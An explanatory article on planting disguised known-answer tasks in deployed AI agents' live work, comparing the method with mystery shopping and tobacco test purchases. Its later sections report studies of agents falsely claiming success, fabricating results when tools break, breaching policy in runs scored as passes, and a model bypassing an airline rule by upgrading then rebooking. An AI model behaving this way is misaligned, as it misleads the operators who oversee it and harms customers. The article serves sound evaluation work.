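# Seeded known-answer tasks for measuring the failures of deployed AI agents

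## What a seeded known-answer task is

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking several steps and using tools such as databases, browsers or email. Companies now let agents answer customers, move money and change records. A seeded known-answer task, or seeded task, is a request that a tester plants in an agent's live work and makes look like any other. The tester writes down the right outcome beforehand and counts any other outcome as a failure. The idea is older than AI. Shops have long hired mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, and software engineers have planted known bugs in programs to see how many reviewers find.

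A real task is one that an actual user or business process gives the agent. The answer key is the outcome, or the set of acceptable outcomes, that the tester sets before sending a seeded task. A trajectory is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did during one task. The failure rate is the share of tasks of a stated kind that the agent gets wrong. If an agent gets 2% of address changes and 10% of disputed charges wrong, its overall failure rate depends on how many of each it handles.

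### Why failures in live use are hard to count

Real tasks come without an answer key. If a customer writes that "the blue one" arrived broken and the agent refunds $38, somebody checking the refund has to redo the work of finding out which item was blue, when it arrived and what the returns policy allows. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists the lack of ground truth for grading among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems, and describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems.

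Some failures give the user no reason to complain. Few customers report a refund that arrived twice. Others stay hidden for weeks: if the agent confirms a new address but never saves it, the customer learns of it when a parcel goes astray, and may well blame the courier. Agents can also cover a failure with a plausible answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes an experiment in which the tools that agents relied on broke down. Between 6% and 26% of the affected runs ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. (That is a rate for runs with broken tools, so it says little about how often fabrication happens on an ordinary day.)

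Even a company that builds the underlying models can struggle to see failures in its own traffic. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one of them affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, yet user reports were a confusing mix that pointed to no single cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, internal checks did not catch the bugs right away, and the company identified them only after many complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces similar trouble with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in the spring of 2026 to three product changes. At first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company's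 own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Claude Code's users are largely programmers, who notice such problems and write about them, while a shop's customers will mostly leave without saying why.

### The example: a retailer's agent

Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent handles 50,000 real tasks a week, of which 60% are refunds, 30% are address changes and 10% are disputed charges. The operator adds 500 seeded tasks, about 1% of the total, in the same proportions. The table gives an invented result for one week, with a 95% interval for sampling error.

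| Type of task | Real tasks | Seeded tasks | Seeded tasks failed | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 30,000 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2.3–6.9% |
| Address change | 15,000 | 150 | 3 | 2% | 0.7–5.7% |
| Disputed charge | 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3–21.4% |
| All | 50,000 | 500 | 20 | 4% | 2.6–6.1% |

If real refunds go wrong as often as seeded ones, the agent mishandles about 1,200 refunds a week, though sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from roughly 700 to 2,100. Both the estimate and the range depend on that assumption. The figure for disputed charges is much less precise because it comes from 50 cases. An operator who cares most about disputes can send more of them and then weight the results to match the real mix of cases.

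### The life of one seeded refund

The tester first chooses a type of request, here a refund, and then a specific case. For example, a $38 kettle arrived damaged 12 days ago, and the policy allows returns for 30 days, so the agent should grant the refund. Other seeds should require a polite refusal, such as a claim for a kettle delivered 41 days ago, because an operator who planted only valid claims would never notice an agent that refunds everybody. For evaluations in general, Anthropic also advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

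The tester then creates an account for the fictitious customer, with a name, an email address, a payment method that the tester controls, and a couple of older orders so that the account does not look newly created. The tester adds the kettle order to the same database that the agent consults for every other customer.

Then, before sending anything, the tester writes the answer key. It might list one refund of $38 to the original payment method, the order marked as refunded, one confirmation email, and no other record changed. Without the last item, an agent that refunded the kettle and also cancelled the customer's toaster order would pass. The test can be no better than this key. The monitoring company AgentStatus showed this with a toy agent in *The State of AI Agent Reliability, Q2 2026* (2026). The company set the agent to answer that the capital of France is Berlin and had a commercial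 monitoring service query it from 28 locations. The check failed at all 28 locations when it looked for the word "Paris", and passed at all 28 when the company changed it to look for "Berlin".

The tester, or a program playing the customer, now sends the request through the normal channel, which for this retailer is the chat window on its website. The request is worded like a customer's and sent at an hour when customers write. A register that the agent cannot read marks the conversation as a seed. If the agent asks for a photograph of the damage, the tester or program has to supply one. Otherwise, nobody interferes with the agent.

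When the agent has finished, the tester compares the final state of the database with the answer key. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of what it did. Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents, notes that an agent run twice with identical code and prompts can call the tool in one run and only say that it did in the other. The tester therefore uses the refund record to judge whether the task failed. The trajectory helps explain why, for instance by showing that the agent misread the delivery date or never called the refund tool.

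Finally, the tester reverses the refund, restores the stock count and removes the order from the business statistics. Without this cleanup, 300 seeded refunds of $38 would add $11,400 of fictitious refunds to the week's accounts, and purchasing staff would start looking for a fault in the kettles. Keeping a seed's effects inside the test is called containment, and it is a separate problem.

### How it differs from other tests

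A seeded task is one that a tester gives to an agent while it is serving customers. The tester decides the correct outcome in advance and makes the task look like the rest of the agent's work. Most familiar tests lack at least one of these properties.

An offline benchmark has known answers but runs on a copy of the system, away from customers. Its results can be mistaken for measurements of the live system. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes a tool that re-tested the instructions of 35 deployed business agents every day for three weeks, in a simulator that supplied canned tool replies and never touched the live agents. The paper's "99% production reliability" is therefore the share of daily simulated test runs without a failure, and doesn't measure what happened to customers.

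In a replay, the operator reruns logged requests. These are realistic because customers wrote them, but they have an answer key only if somebody has labelled them. Fini's *AI Agent Testing*, a vendor's glossary, lists both the replay of labelled tickets and a live variant called shadow testing. In shadow testing, the agent drafts replies to current traffic, and the tester compares each draft with what a human employee sent. The agent's answers don't reach customers in either case.

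A trial release gives a new version of the agent to a small share of users. The requests are real, so again there is no answer key, and the operator can only compare the two versions on measures such as complaints and completed tasks.

The closest alternative to seeded known-answer tasks is to have a reviewer or an automatic grader judge finished trajectories from a sample of real tasks. The great advantage is that these are the tasks the operator cares about. But the judge has to work out the right answer afterwards, and judges differ. Agreement can be higher with an answer key, which is a good part of the case for having one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two language models that sorted agents' behaviour into categories agreed only moderately, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the same runs, agreement rose to 0.91 when the agent's answer was compared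 with a known truth.

An adversarial attack test sends hostile input to make the agent leak data or break policy. It measures how well the agent resists an attacker, not the share of ordinary refunds it gets wrong. Engineers also deliberately break components the agent depends on. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends simulating tool outages and corrupted messages in a staging or dedicated test environment. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted decoy tools, rather than tasks, among an agent's real tools in a sandbox, so that a wrong choice would reveal what kind of mistake the agent had made.

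A scheduled uptime probe checks whether the agent responds, but some probes also check the answer. AgentStatus' *Evaluation Prompts* describes sending live agents questions such as "What is 2+2?" at every check. Hamming's *Health checks* advertises hourly test calls to voice agents. Suppose the retailer sent the same valid refund request every hour from the same account. The request would reach the live agent and have an answer key, so it is hard to say whether it is a seeded task or an uptime probe.

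An hourly probe that repeats the same kettle return is not a seeded task in the sense used here. No real customer returns a kettle 168 times a week, so the probe does not look like a real task. More important, 168 passes are 168 observations of one easy case, and they provide almost no information about the other 30,000 refunds. Operators also tune probes to detect outages. AgentStatus counts an agent as up if it passes 95% of its prompts, so our retailer's agent, with its 4% failure rate, would count as up. Shankaran, founder of the voice-agent company CallSphere, advises raising an alarm after three consecutive failures. With one probe an hour and independent failures at a rate of 4%, that alarm would take nearly two years on average to go off. The difference between a probe and a seeded task is one of degree, though. If the retailer varied the account, the wording, the order and the hour,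 and drew the cases from the real mix of refunds, the probe would become a seeded task.

### Measuring the agent, and measuring whoever checks it

Besides measuring the agent, seeded tasks can measure how well people or programs detect its failures. Suppose the retailer's reviewers read all 500 seeded trajectories along with some real ones, without knowing which are which. The operator knows that 20 of the 500 failed. If the reviewers flag 12 of those 20, their capture rate (the share of failures they flag) is 60%. If they also flag 24 of the 480 successes, their false-alarm rate is 5%.

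Twenty failures are few for measuring reviewers, and a better agent produces even fewer. So a tester who wants to measure the reviewers will usually create failures, for example by slipping in a trajectory that ends with a refund to the wrong customer. This is called fault seeding, and it doesn't measure how often the agent itself fails. A reviewer could catch every planted fault whether the agent gets one refund in ten wrong or one in a thousand.

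Planted failures may also be easier to detect than natural ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a test of automatic monitors on thirty runs with no planted failures. Eleven runs still went wrong, three of them with fabricated counts. The monitors that watched the agent's behaviour caught one of those three, and 36% of healthy runs set off a false alarm even against a baseline matched to the same conditions. Three fabrications are far too few to estimate a rate, and these runs used a setting that makes a model's output more random, but the result is a reason not to quote a capture rate from planted failures alone.

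### What operators do now

As of early December 2026, no operator or outside auditor appears to have published a failure rate from disguised known-answer tasks in an agent's live traffic. Companies may well measure this rate privately, but they have little reason to publish it.

Published accounts mostly describe the undisguised version. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) explains how to send "golden queries" to a live agent and check that the reply contains the expected information and that the agent called the right tools. Shankaran says that CallSphere places six test calls a minute and runs three longer transactions every fifteen minutes. In one of the calls, a synthetic caller asks to verify insurance, which is closer to a customer's request than simple arithmetic is. These accounts show that the practice exists but give no evidence of how many real failures it finds,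 and AgentStatus concedes that its prompts miss subtle decline and errors specific to the agent's field.

Outsiders test live products too. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker that runs Claude Code every day on a fixed set of programming problems to detect statistically significant declines in performance. It tests the real product against known answers, but the tasks come from a benchmark rather than the mix of work that users bring. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) presents a related method for language models offered as online services. The method uses ordinary prompts to detect whether a model's behaviour has changed, but does not check whether that behaviour was correct.

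The closest example to mystery shopping is a test of 15 live shopping agents by the vendor Alhena, reported in *The State of Agentic CX in 2026* (2026). All 15 agents could answer questions, four could carry out an action, and one remembered the shopper on a return visit. Alhena has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the figures show which agents have an ability, not how often any of them fails.

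Among AI laboratories, Anthropic has come closest to announcing something like this. After the 2025 bugs, it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, according to the summary in Learn Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Known tests would then run on the same systems customers use, but the plan doesn't call for hiding them among customers' requests.

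## Mystery shopping and test purchases

Shops have used people posing as customers to test their staff since at least the 1940s. The company first lists what it wants its staff to do, such as greet customers within two minutes or quote the current price. The company, or an agency it hires, turns this list into a checklist and writes a script covering whom the shopper should play and what to ask for. It then recruits shoppers whom the staff don't know. Each shopper memorises the script and the checklist, makes the visit, and fills in the form only after leaving, because carrying a clipboard would reveal the test. The agency converts the answers into points and gives each outlet a score.

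A seeded refund follows much the same steps. The fictitious customer with the broken kettle is the script, and the answer key is a short checklist. Both methods show whether staff or software followed a procedure, which a satisfaction survey can't do, since it mostly collects opinions about how the service went. (Industry codes advise companies not to punish individual employees for a bad score.)

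### How far to trust the shopper

Shoppers have to remember what to look for and then remember what they saw, and they can fail at either. Duurland (2017), in *The Reliability of Mystery Shopping Reports*, measured how often they fail by giving shoppers a known-answer test. Duurland told 94 students at the University of Twente that they were assessing the university's student-services desk. Each had ten minutes to study a checklist and a script in which they played a second-year student interested in a theology minor in another town. The checklist included six factual questions to which Duurland knew the answers, such as how many bells were on the desk and which opening times were written at the entrance. The desk staff knew about the experiment. They could also recognise the shoppers because all 94 told the same story, which would have spoiled the test in a real programme.

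On average the students got 3.71 of the six facts right, or 62%. The 58 who felt they had enough time to look around scored 71%, and the other 36 scored 48%. Students with some experience of mystery shopping scored 75%, against 59% for the rest, but there were only 18 of them. Waiting before filling in the form made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 66% straight after the visit, 58% an hour later and 61% a day later. Professionals might well do better than students earning course credit or a cinema ticket, but these were plain facts that the shoppers knew they would have to report.

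Opinions were also less reliable because of what psychologists call a halo effect, in which one strong impression affects other judgements. In about half the visits, the employee pretended never to have heard of the other university and asked the student to come back later. These students rated the employee's friendliness, neatness and organisation at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.43 among the other students. An employee acting ignorant may really have seemed less friendly, so the halo effect may not explain the whole difference. But these students also gave the desk lower marks for keeping accurate records, which they had no way of seeing. The two groups' ratings of the room hardly differed.

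Duurland calculated that if each shopper is right 71% of the time, an outlet needs nine visits for the majority answer to a factual question to be right more than 90% of the time. This assumes that shoppers make mistakes independently. If the brand name on a screen is hard to read, most of the nine shoppers will get it wrong, and adding more visits won't correct the majority answer.

Finn and Kayandé's 1999 psychometric study, as Duurland summarises it, suggests that companies needed at least forty visits per outlet before a score described the outlet and not just one shopper's experience on one afternoon. Companies made about 3.5 visits per outlet on average. The study also found that individual mystery shoppers gave better data than individual customers did.

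A standard formula shows how the two numbers can differ so much. Let r be the share of the variation in single-visit scores that comes from lasting differences between outlets. The rest comes from factors such as the shopper, the employee on duty and the length of the queue. When scores are averaged over n visits, the share from lasting differences becomes nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). If r were 9% (a figure invented for illustration), lasting differences would account for only 26% of the variation in averages of 3.5 visits, but 80% in averages of forty.

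A seeded refund avoids most of the shopper's errors, because a program checks the refund record and the result doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion of the agent's manners. The number of visits is still a problem, but for a different reason, as a comparison with test purchases shows.

### Test purchases and the Synar programme

The law determines the right response to a test purchase, whereas a mystery shopper often has to judge whether the service was good. If a 16-year-old asks for cigarettes, the shop must refuse, and the tester only has to record whether it did. In Britain, councils send child volunteers to buy age-restricted goods. The United States has run a nationwide programme for tobacco since the 1990s under the Synar amendment.

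The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency in charge, issued the detailed rules in January 1996. Every state must carry out random, unannounced inspections of tobacco outlets each year and report the results. The legal age was 18 at first and is now 21. According to Nevada DPBH's *Nevada's Annual Synar Report for FFY 2025*, the share of retailers that sell to an underage buyer must stay below 20%. A state that misses the target can lose federal money for its addiction services. Around 2013, the penalty was 40% of the grant.

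To run the survey, a state needs a sampling frame, the list from which it draws its sample. Ideally, the list includes every shop that sells tobacco. North Dakota uses its list of licensed tobacco retailers, which is convenient but misses anyone selling without a licence. The state picks shops at random, sends a young person into each to ask for tobacco, and counts the sales.

If some shops were more likely to be selected than others, the state has to weight the results. Suppose it inspects one in five city shops and one in two rural shops. Each city shop in the sample then stands for five shops and each rural shop for two. The correction can be small. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025* lists weighted and unweighted rates for every year from 2011 to 2024, and they never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

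The sample also has to be big enough. Federal guidance has asked states to keep the upper 95% confidence limit within three percentage points of the estimate. In Indiana, 10.5% of a random sample of about 350 retailers sold to the underage buyer in 2025, according to Vincennes PBS's *Indiana reports drop in illegal tobacco sales*. If we treat this as a simple random sample, the upper limit is about 2.7 points above the estimate, so Indiana can be fairly confident that its true rate is below about 13%, well under the ceiling.

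The national average violation rate, weighted by state population, fell from 40.1% in fiscal year 1997 to 8.5% in 2011 and was 9.6% in 2018, according to SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*. SAMHSA's *Synar Program Annual Reports* put it at 9.8% in 2014, the year a state failed to comply for the first time since 2005. More recent figures come from individual states. North Dakota's weighted violation rate was 16.8% in 2024. The State of Oklahoma's *Oklahoma's continued success in curbing retailers selling tobacco to underage youth* (2025) gives a compliance rate of 87.7% for 2025, or a violation rate of about 12.3%.

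Sampling error can't explain a fall from 40% to under 10%. But the states report their own rates and can lose money if those rates are too high, so they have little reason to send in their most convincing buyers. North Dakota's weighted rate fell from 17.8% in 2015 to 3.4% in 2016, then rose from 5.7% in 2020 to 15.0% in 2021. Even with only 100 inspections a year, chance would rarely produce a drop as large as the first. The later rise may be partly due to the increase in the federal minimum age from 18 to 21 at the end of 2019. Shopkeepers may have changed their habits, but the buyers may also have looked older or asked differently, and choosing shops at random doesn't correct for changes in the buyers.

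The violation rate is also a share of shops rather than sales, so a busy petrol station and a village shop count equally if they had the same chance of selection. Teenagers who want cigarettes don't pick shops at random. They go back to the ones that never ask for identification, so they can succeed much more than 10% of the time even if the violation rate is 10%.

### Sampling shops and sampling requests

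In a Synar inspection, a young person walks into a shop and asks for tobacco. The request is nearly the same each time, but the shops differ in their owners, training and clerks. A random sample of shops captures most of that variation.

The retailer's agent is in nearly the opposite position. It is close to a single shop, with the same model, instructions and tools behind every conversation, but it receives 50,000 different requests a week. An operator who copied Synar literally would send the same kettle return at 500 random moments from 500 random accounts. The sample would be properly random but would have the same weakness as the hourly probe.

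Repeating a few varied scripts many times can still give a misleading failure rate. Suppose that 4% of refund requests contain something the agent always gets wrong, such as a purchase partly paid for with a gift card, and that it handles all the others correctly. The operator writes ten scripts, each based on a randomly chosen request, and sends each one fifty times. The chance that none of the ten involves the gift-card problem is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66%, and in that case all 500 runs pass. Someone who treated them as 500 independent refunds would conclude that the failure rate was almost certainly below 0.6%. Otherwise, at least one script fails all fifty times, and the estimate is 10% or more. If the operator instead sends 500 different requests drawn at random from the real mix, about 20 should fail, and the count will usually be between 12 and 29.

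Real agents are less consistent than this. The same request can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday, so repeating it helps measure how reliably the agent handles it. Repetition still provides no information about gift cards if none of the scripts mentions them.

Sending seeds at random times can catch failures that come and go. One of the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, and an operator who sent every seed at nine in the morning could have missed it. Varying the account may help too, if the agent treats a customer of ten years differently from a new one. The operator also has to vary the product, the wording, the relevant clause of the returns policy and the customer's mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which they occur in real requests.

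Gallup made a similar complaint about mystery shopping, arguing that customers shop at different times and care about different things, so mystery shoppers can't reflect the range of customers' experiences. Gallup sells customer surveys, which compete with mystery shopping. Its objection has little force against a test of whether a clerk asks for identification, but much more against 500 copies of one kettle return.

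An operator's closest equivalent to a register of licensed shops is its log of past requests. The operator can draw 300 refund requests at random from last month's log and rebuild each one around a fictitious customer and a known purchase, keeping features of the original such as a rambling explanation or a missing order number. The log won't include requests about products that aren't on sale yet, or requests from customers who gave up before writing.

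### Outsiders' tests of live AI services

An outside tester usually has no log to take requests from, but can have experts write them. In *Exploratory study*, a French paper by Abensur Vuillaume, Turpinier and colleagues (2023), doctors chose 44 common diseases and wrote five patient cases for each, 220 in all, each with a fixed diagnosis. In the autumn of 2021, trained actors played each patient twice, once for a symptom checker (a program that questions patients and suggests diagnoses) and once for an emergency doctor on a conference call. The program found the main diagnosis in 30% of cases and the emergency doctors in 81%. The program correctly judged whether a case was a life-threatening emergency 71% of the time, compared with 96% for the doctors.

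The software is too old for its score to be a good guide to current systems, and nobody disguised the test. Testing a program and doctors on the same patients is a good way to compare them, but the mix of cases was artificial. The 220 cases included five ankle sprains and five aortic dissections (tears in the body's main artery), although sprains are far more common. The 30% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the program would have been right for the patients who actually used it.

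The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants with questions that audiences had asked. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Most of the broadcasters translated the questions into their own language. Journalists from the 22 broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

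The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, and the other three assistants in 30% to 37%. In the BBC's own figures, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round of the research to 37%.

Only some of the 30 questions had known answers. The number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup is a matter of record, but journalists had to judge how the assistants handled the question of whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. The journalists also had an interest in the results. They worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their material, and one of the things they rated was how the assistants had used that material.

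The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 9% of the answers about the World Cup and in 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, so they might have scored better in a quiet month. If the 30 questions had been a random sample of all news questions, a spread of this size would mean a margin of error on the average of roughly four percentage points either way. Treating the 2,709 answers as independent would give a margin of less than two points. But the questions weren't a random sample, because the organisers chose them to be relevant in many countries.

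The broadcasters also began each question with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would write. This may have caused some of the sourcing errors. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the assistant presented a satirical Radio France segment as news and linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*.

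A larger test took place before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026) reports on it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the research from the firm Dewey Digital. By late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions covered candidates, policies and controversies as well as voting rules. The researchers took them word for word from Google's autocomplete, which suggests searches as somebody types. For an outsider this is a sensible substitute for a log, since it reflects what many people look up. However, it favours common questions, and people may well write longer questions to a chatbot than to a search engine.

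Voting logistics suit a known-answer test because deadlines and polling places are public record. Keeping the answer key correct still takes work. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that the rules vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and that details change with every election.

In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. An answer key that counts every factual error as a failure therefore gives more than twice the failure rate of one that counts only the harmful errors. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated in one case in three, Copilot's in one in four and ChatGPT's in one in ten. The October announcement left the full methodology to a report planned for November, so these figures are hard to assess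 from the announcement alone.

The researchers also asked some questions in both English and Spanish. On voting, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Fair-housing groups in the United States have long made similar comparisons by sending two testers with matching finances, one black and one white, to ask about the same flat and checking whether the landlord treats them differently. A retailer could do the same by sending pairs of refund requests that differ only in language or in the customer's name. It would learn something from a difference in outcomes even if it could not say beforehand what the right outcome was.

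These tests of chatbots' answers about news and voting are the closest published equivalents to seeded tasks in a live AI system. They are simpler because the tester only has to read the answers, not check refund records.

### Testing through the users' own channel

The voting test led to a dispute over whether the researchers had tested the right product. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, NPR reported in November 2026. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

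A developer interface lets programmers send text to a model from their own software. The chatbot on a company's website may use the same model but add further instructions, web search, filters and notices. Testers like the developer interface because a program can send thousands of questions through it. About 50 experts used developer interfaces to test five models on election questions in January 2024, and rated half of the answers inaccurate. According to their account in the Las Vegas Sun, these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but other AI services are built on them. That makes the method reasonable for studying the models underneath many products, but weak for finding out what a voter sees on a particular website.

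Two channels with comparable overall error rates can still fail on different questions, with one getting deadlines wrong and the other polling places. A better check is to send each question through both channels at the same time and look at the cases where they disagree. Suppose a tester does this with 200 questions. Both channels are right on 150 and wrong on 30. Only the developer interface is wrong on another 15, and only the website is wrong on the last 5. The error rates are then 22.5% for the developer interface and 17.5% for the website. If the two channels were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would come up about one time in 25. This is fair but not overwhelming evidence that the developer interface makes the product look worse than it is.

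A retailer's tester faces the same choice. Sending the refund request straight to the model, along with the retailer's instructions, is quick and easy, but it skips the login page, the chat window and any rule that passes large refunds to an employee. These omissions can bias the result in either direction. If the chat window fails to upload customers' photographs, the agent will mishandle real claims that it would handle correctly in the test. If an employee stops every wrong refund above $200, the tester will count failures that never reach a customer. The tester can't know in advance which effect is larger, so the seeds should go through the chat window. If a third of the retailer's customers write by email, a third of the seeds should arrive by email.

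## When the right outcome is known

The tester of a seeded task fixes the right outcome in advance, so a program only has to compare the company's records with that outcome. Because nobody has to judge whether the agent did well, the failure rate isn't affected by a judge's mistakes.

Deciding the right outcome before the test stops the tester from adjusting the standard to suit what the agent did. The right outcome is also easier to know because the tester invents the facts. For example, a tester who chose the date a kettle arrived doesn't have to investigate it. But deciding early doesn't make the tester any less likely to misread the returns policy.

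The comparison works only if the program reads the right records. A program that checks the order but not the payment will pass an agent that marked the kettle as refunded but sent no money.

Only the final comparison in a seeded task requires no judgment. Someone still has to decide that a refund is right and a voucher is wrong, but seeding lets the tester do this when they know all the facts, can ask a colleague, and haven't yet read the agent's own account of its work.

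### Agents that report success after failing

An agent's account of its work can be badly misleading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term false success for a failed task that the agent reports as done, and counts such cases in two sets of simulated tasks. In one set, tau2-bench, agents work in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, while another language model plays the customer. The answer key is the state the database should be in at the end. Agents built on eight families of models failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. The closing message claimed that the job was done in 45% to 48% of the failures at the airline and the shop, but in 3% at the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result. The rate of false success among failures ranged from 13% to 79% between models.

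In AppWorld, coding agents handle email, shopping and payments in simulated apps. Agents reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with an explicit report. In tau2-bench, agents falsely reported success in about 6% of all runs, counting both successes and failures.

Advani then had five language models read tau2-bench trajectories and judge whether the agent had completed the task. The study scored each grader by the chance that it rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score across the five models and five prompt styles was 0.64. Giving the graders the task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help. They tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. On AppWorld, where they had to tell false successes from failures the agent admitted,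 the best score was 0.54.

If an operator sent the most suspicious 10% of trajectories to human reviewers, the best grader would catch 13% of false successes, while a simple classifier trained on word patterns would catch 72%. This comparison is unfair to the grader, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of its test set but only about 7% of the classifier's. When nearly half of a set is false successes, flagging a tenth of the set can catch at most about a fifth of them. Still, 13% is a poor result, since random flagging would have caught 10%.

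The graders were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The labels are also imperfect, since in tau2-bench a failed run counted as a false success if its closing message contained phrases typical of a completed job. That would include an agent that booked the wrong flight and accurately described the booking. Even so, a confident message can't affect the result when a program checks the outcome by querying the database.

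### Kinds of answer key

| Kind of key | Example for the kettle | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | The agent states a refund of $38 | The agent names the right sum and never pays it |
| Final database state | One refund of $38 to the original card, and the order marked as refunded | Another outcome that is just as good |
| List of acceptable end states | The refund, or a new kettle if the customer agrees to one | An acceptable outcome that nobody listed |
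| Forbidden side effects | No other order changes | Damage in records that the program doesn't compare |
| Rubric | The agent explained the decision clearly | Whatever the judge misses |

An exact value is the simplest answer key, but the tester has to decide how closely an answer must match it. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce scientific results. According to Anthropic, the grader was rejecting 96.12 where the key had 96.124991. After the company fixed this and other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%.

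tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, compares the final database with a target state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this as an unambiguous criterion for success. It is unambiguous in the sense that two programs will always return the same verdict. But Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found tau-bench tasks whose keys left out legitimate ways of resolving the request. In some of them, one check accepted the alternative and another penalised it.

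Listing forbidden side effects catches some of the most expensive errors. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a simulated case in which an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A test that checked only whether a booking was made could have passed the agent.

A rubric is a list of qualities for a person or a language model to assess. Anthropic's example refund test combines several kinds of key. A program checks that the refund exists and that the agent verified the customer's identity, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy. The judge's errors affect only the verdict on empathy, if the tester reports that verdict separately.

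### Clarifying questions and forbidden routes

Suppose the fictitious customer has bought two kettles and writes only that "the kettle" is broken. The agent should ask which one. If the account shows only one kettle, asking wastes the customer's time but does little harm. The tester can handle both cases by giving the customer a fixed set of facts and grading the state of the records when the conversation ends.

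The answer to the question then becomes part of the test, and whoever plays the customer can make the result unreliable. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, has an error category for simulated customers who help the agent pass when it shouldn't, by giving wrong information or departing from their instructions. Cao and colleagues found simulated customers who confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry out the action and some runs passed by accident.

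An agent can also reach the right state by breaking the rules, for instance by refunding the kettle before checking who is asking. If the customer is genuine, the records will still be correct, but the same behaviour could give a refund to a thief. Cao and colleagues looked for improper conduct in runs that tau-bench had counted as successes, using agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They found it in 27% to 78% of these runs, depending on the model and the type of task. Their broad definition included breaching or misstating the policy, inventing data, claiming actions that never happened, ignoring the customer's wishes and leaving questions unanswered.

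GPT-5 did most of the judging, so the results again depended on a model judge. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the flags. This is good evidence that the flags were sound, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

Some broken rules matter much less than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines trajectories with perfect tau2-bench scores. In 128 of the 140 by Claude, the agent broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Few businesses would consider a refund failed for that reason. A tester can pick the steps that matter, such as an identity check before any payment, and have a program look for them in the log. Anthropic advises against prescribing the whole sequence of steps because agents often find valid routes that the tester didn't foresee.

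### When the key is wrong

In tau2-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a way around an airline policy that forbade changes to basic economy bookings. The answer key accepted only a refusal. According to the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, the agent upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed for that cabin. The benchmark counted this as a failure. The airline would probably agree, since the rule exists to prevent such changes, but the customer had done nothing wrong and the agent had followed the letter of the policy. Anthropic concluded that the airline tasks were not a reliable measure of whether agents follow policy.

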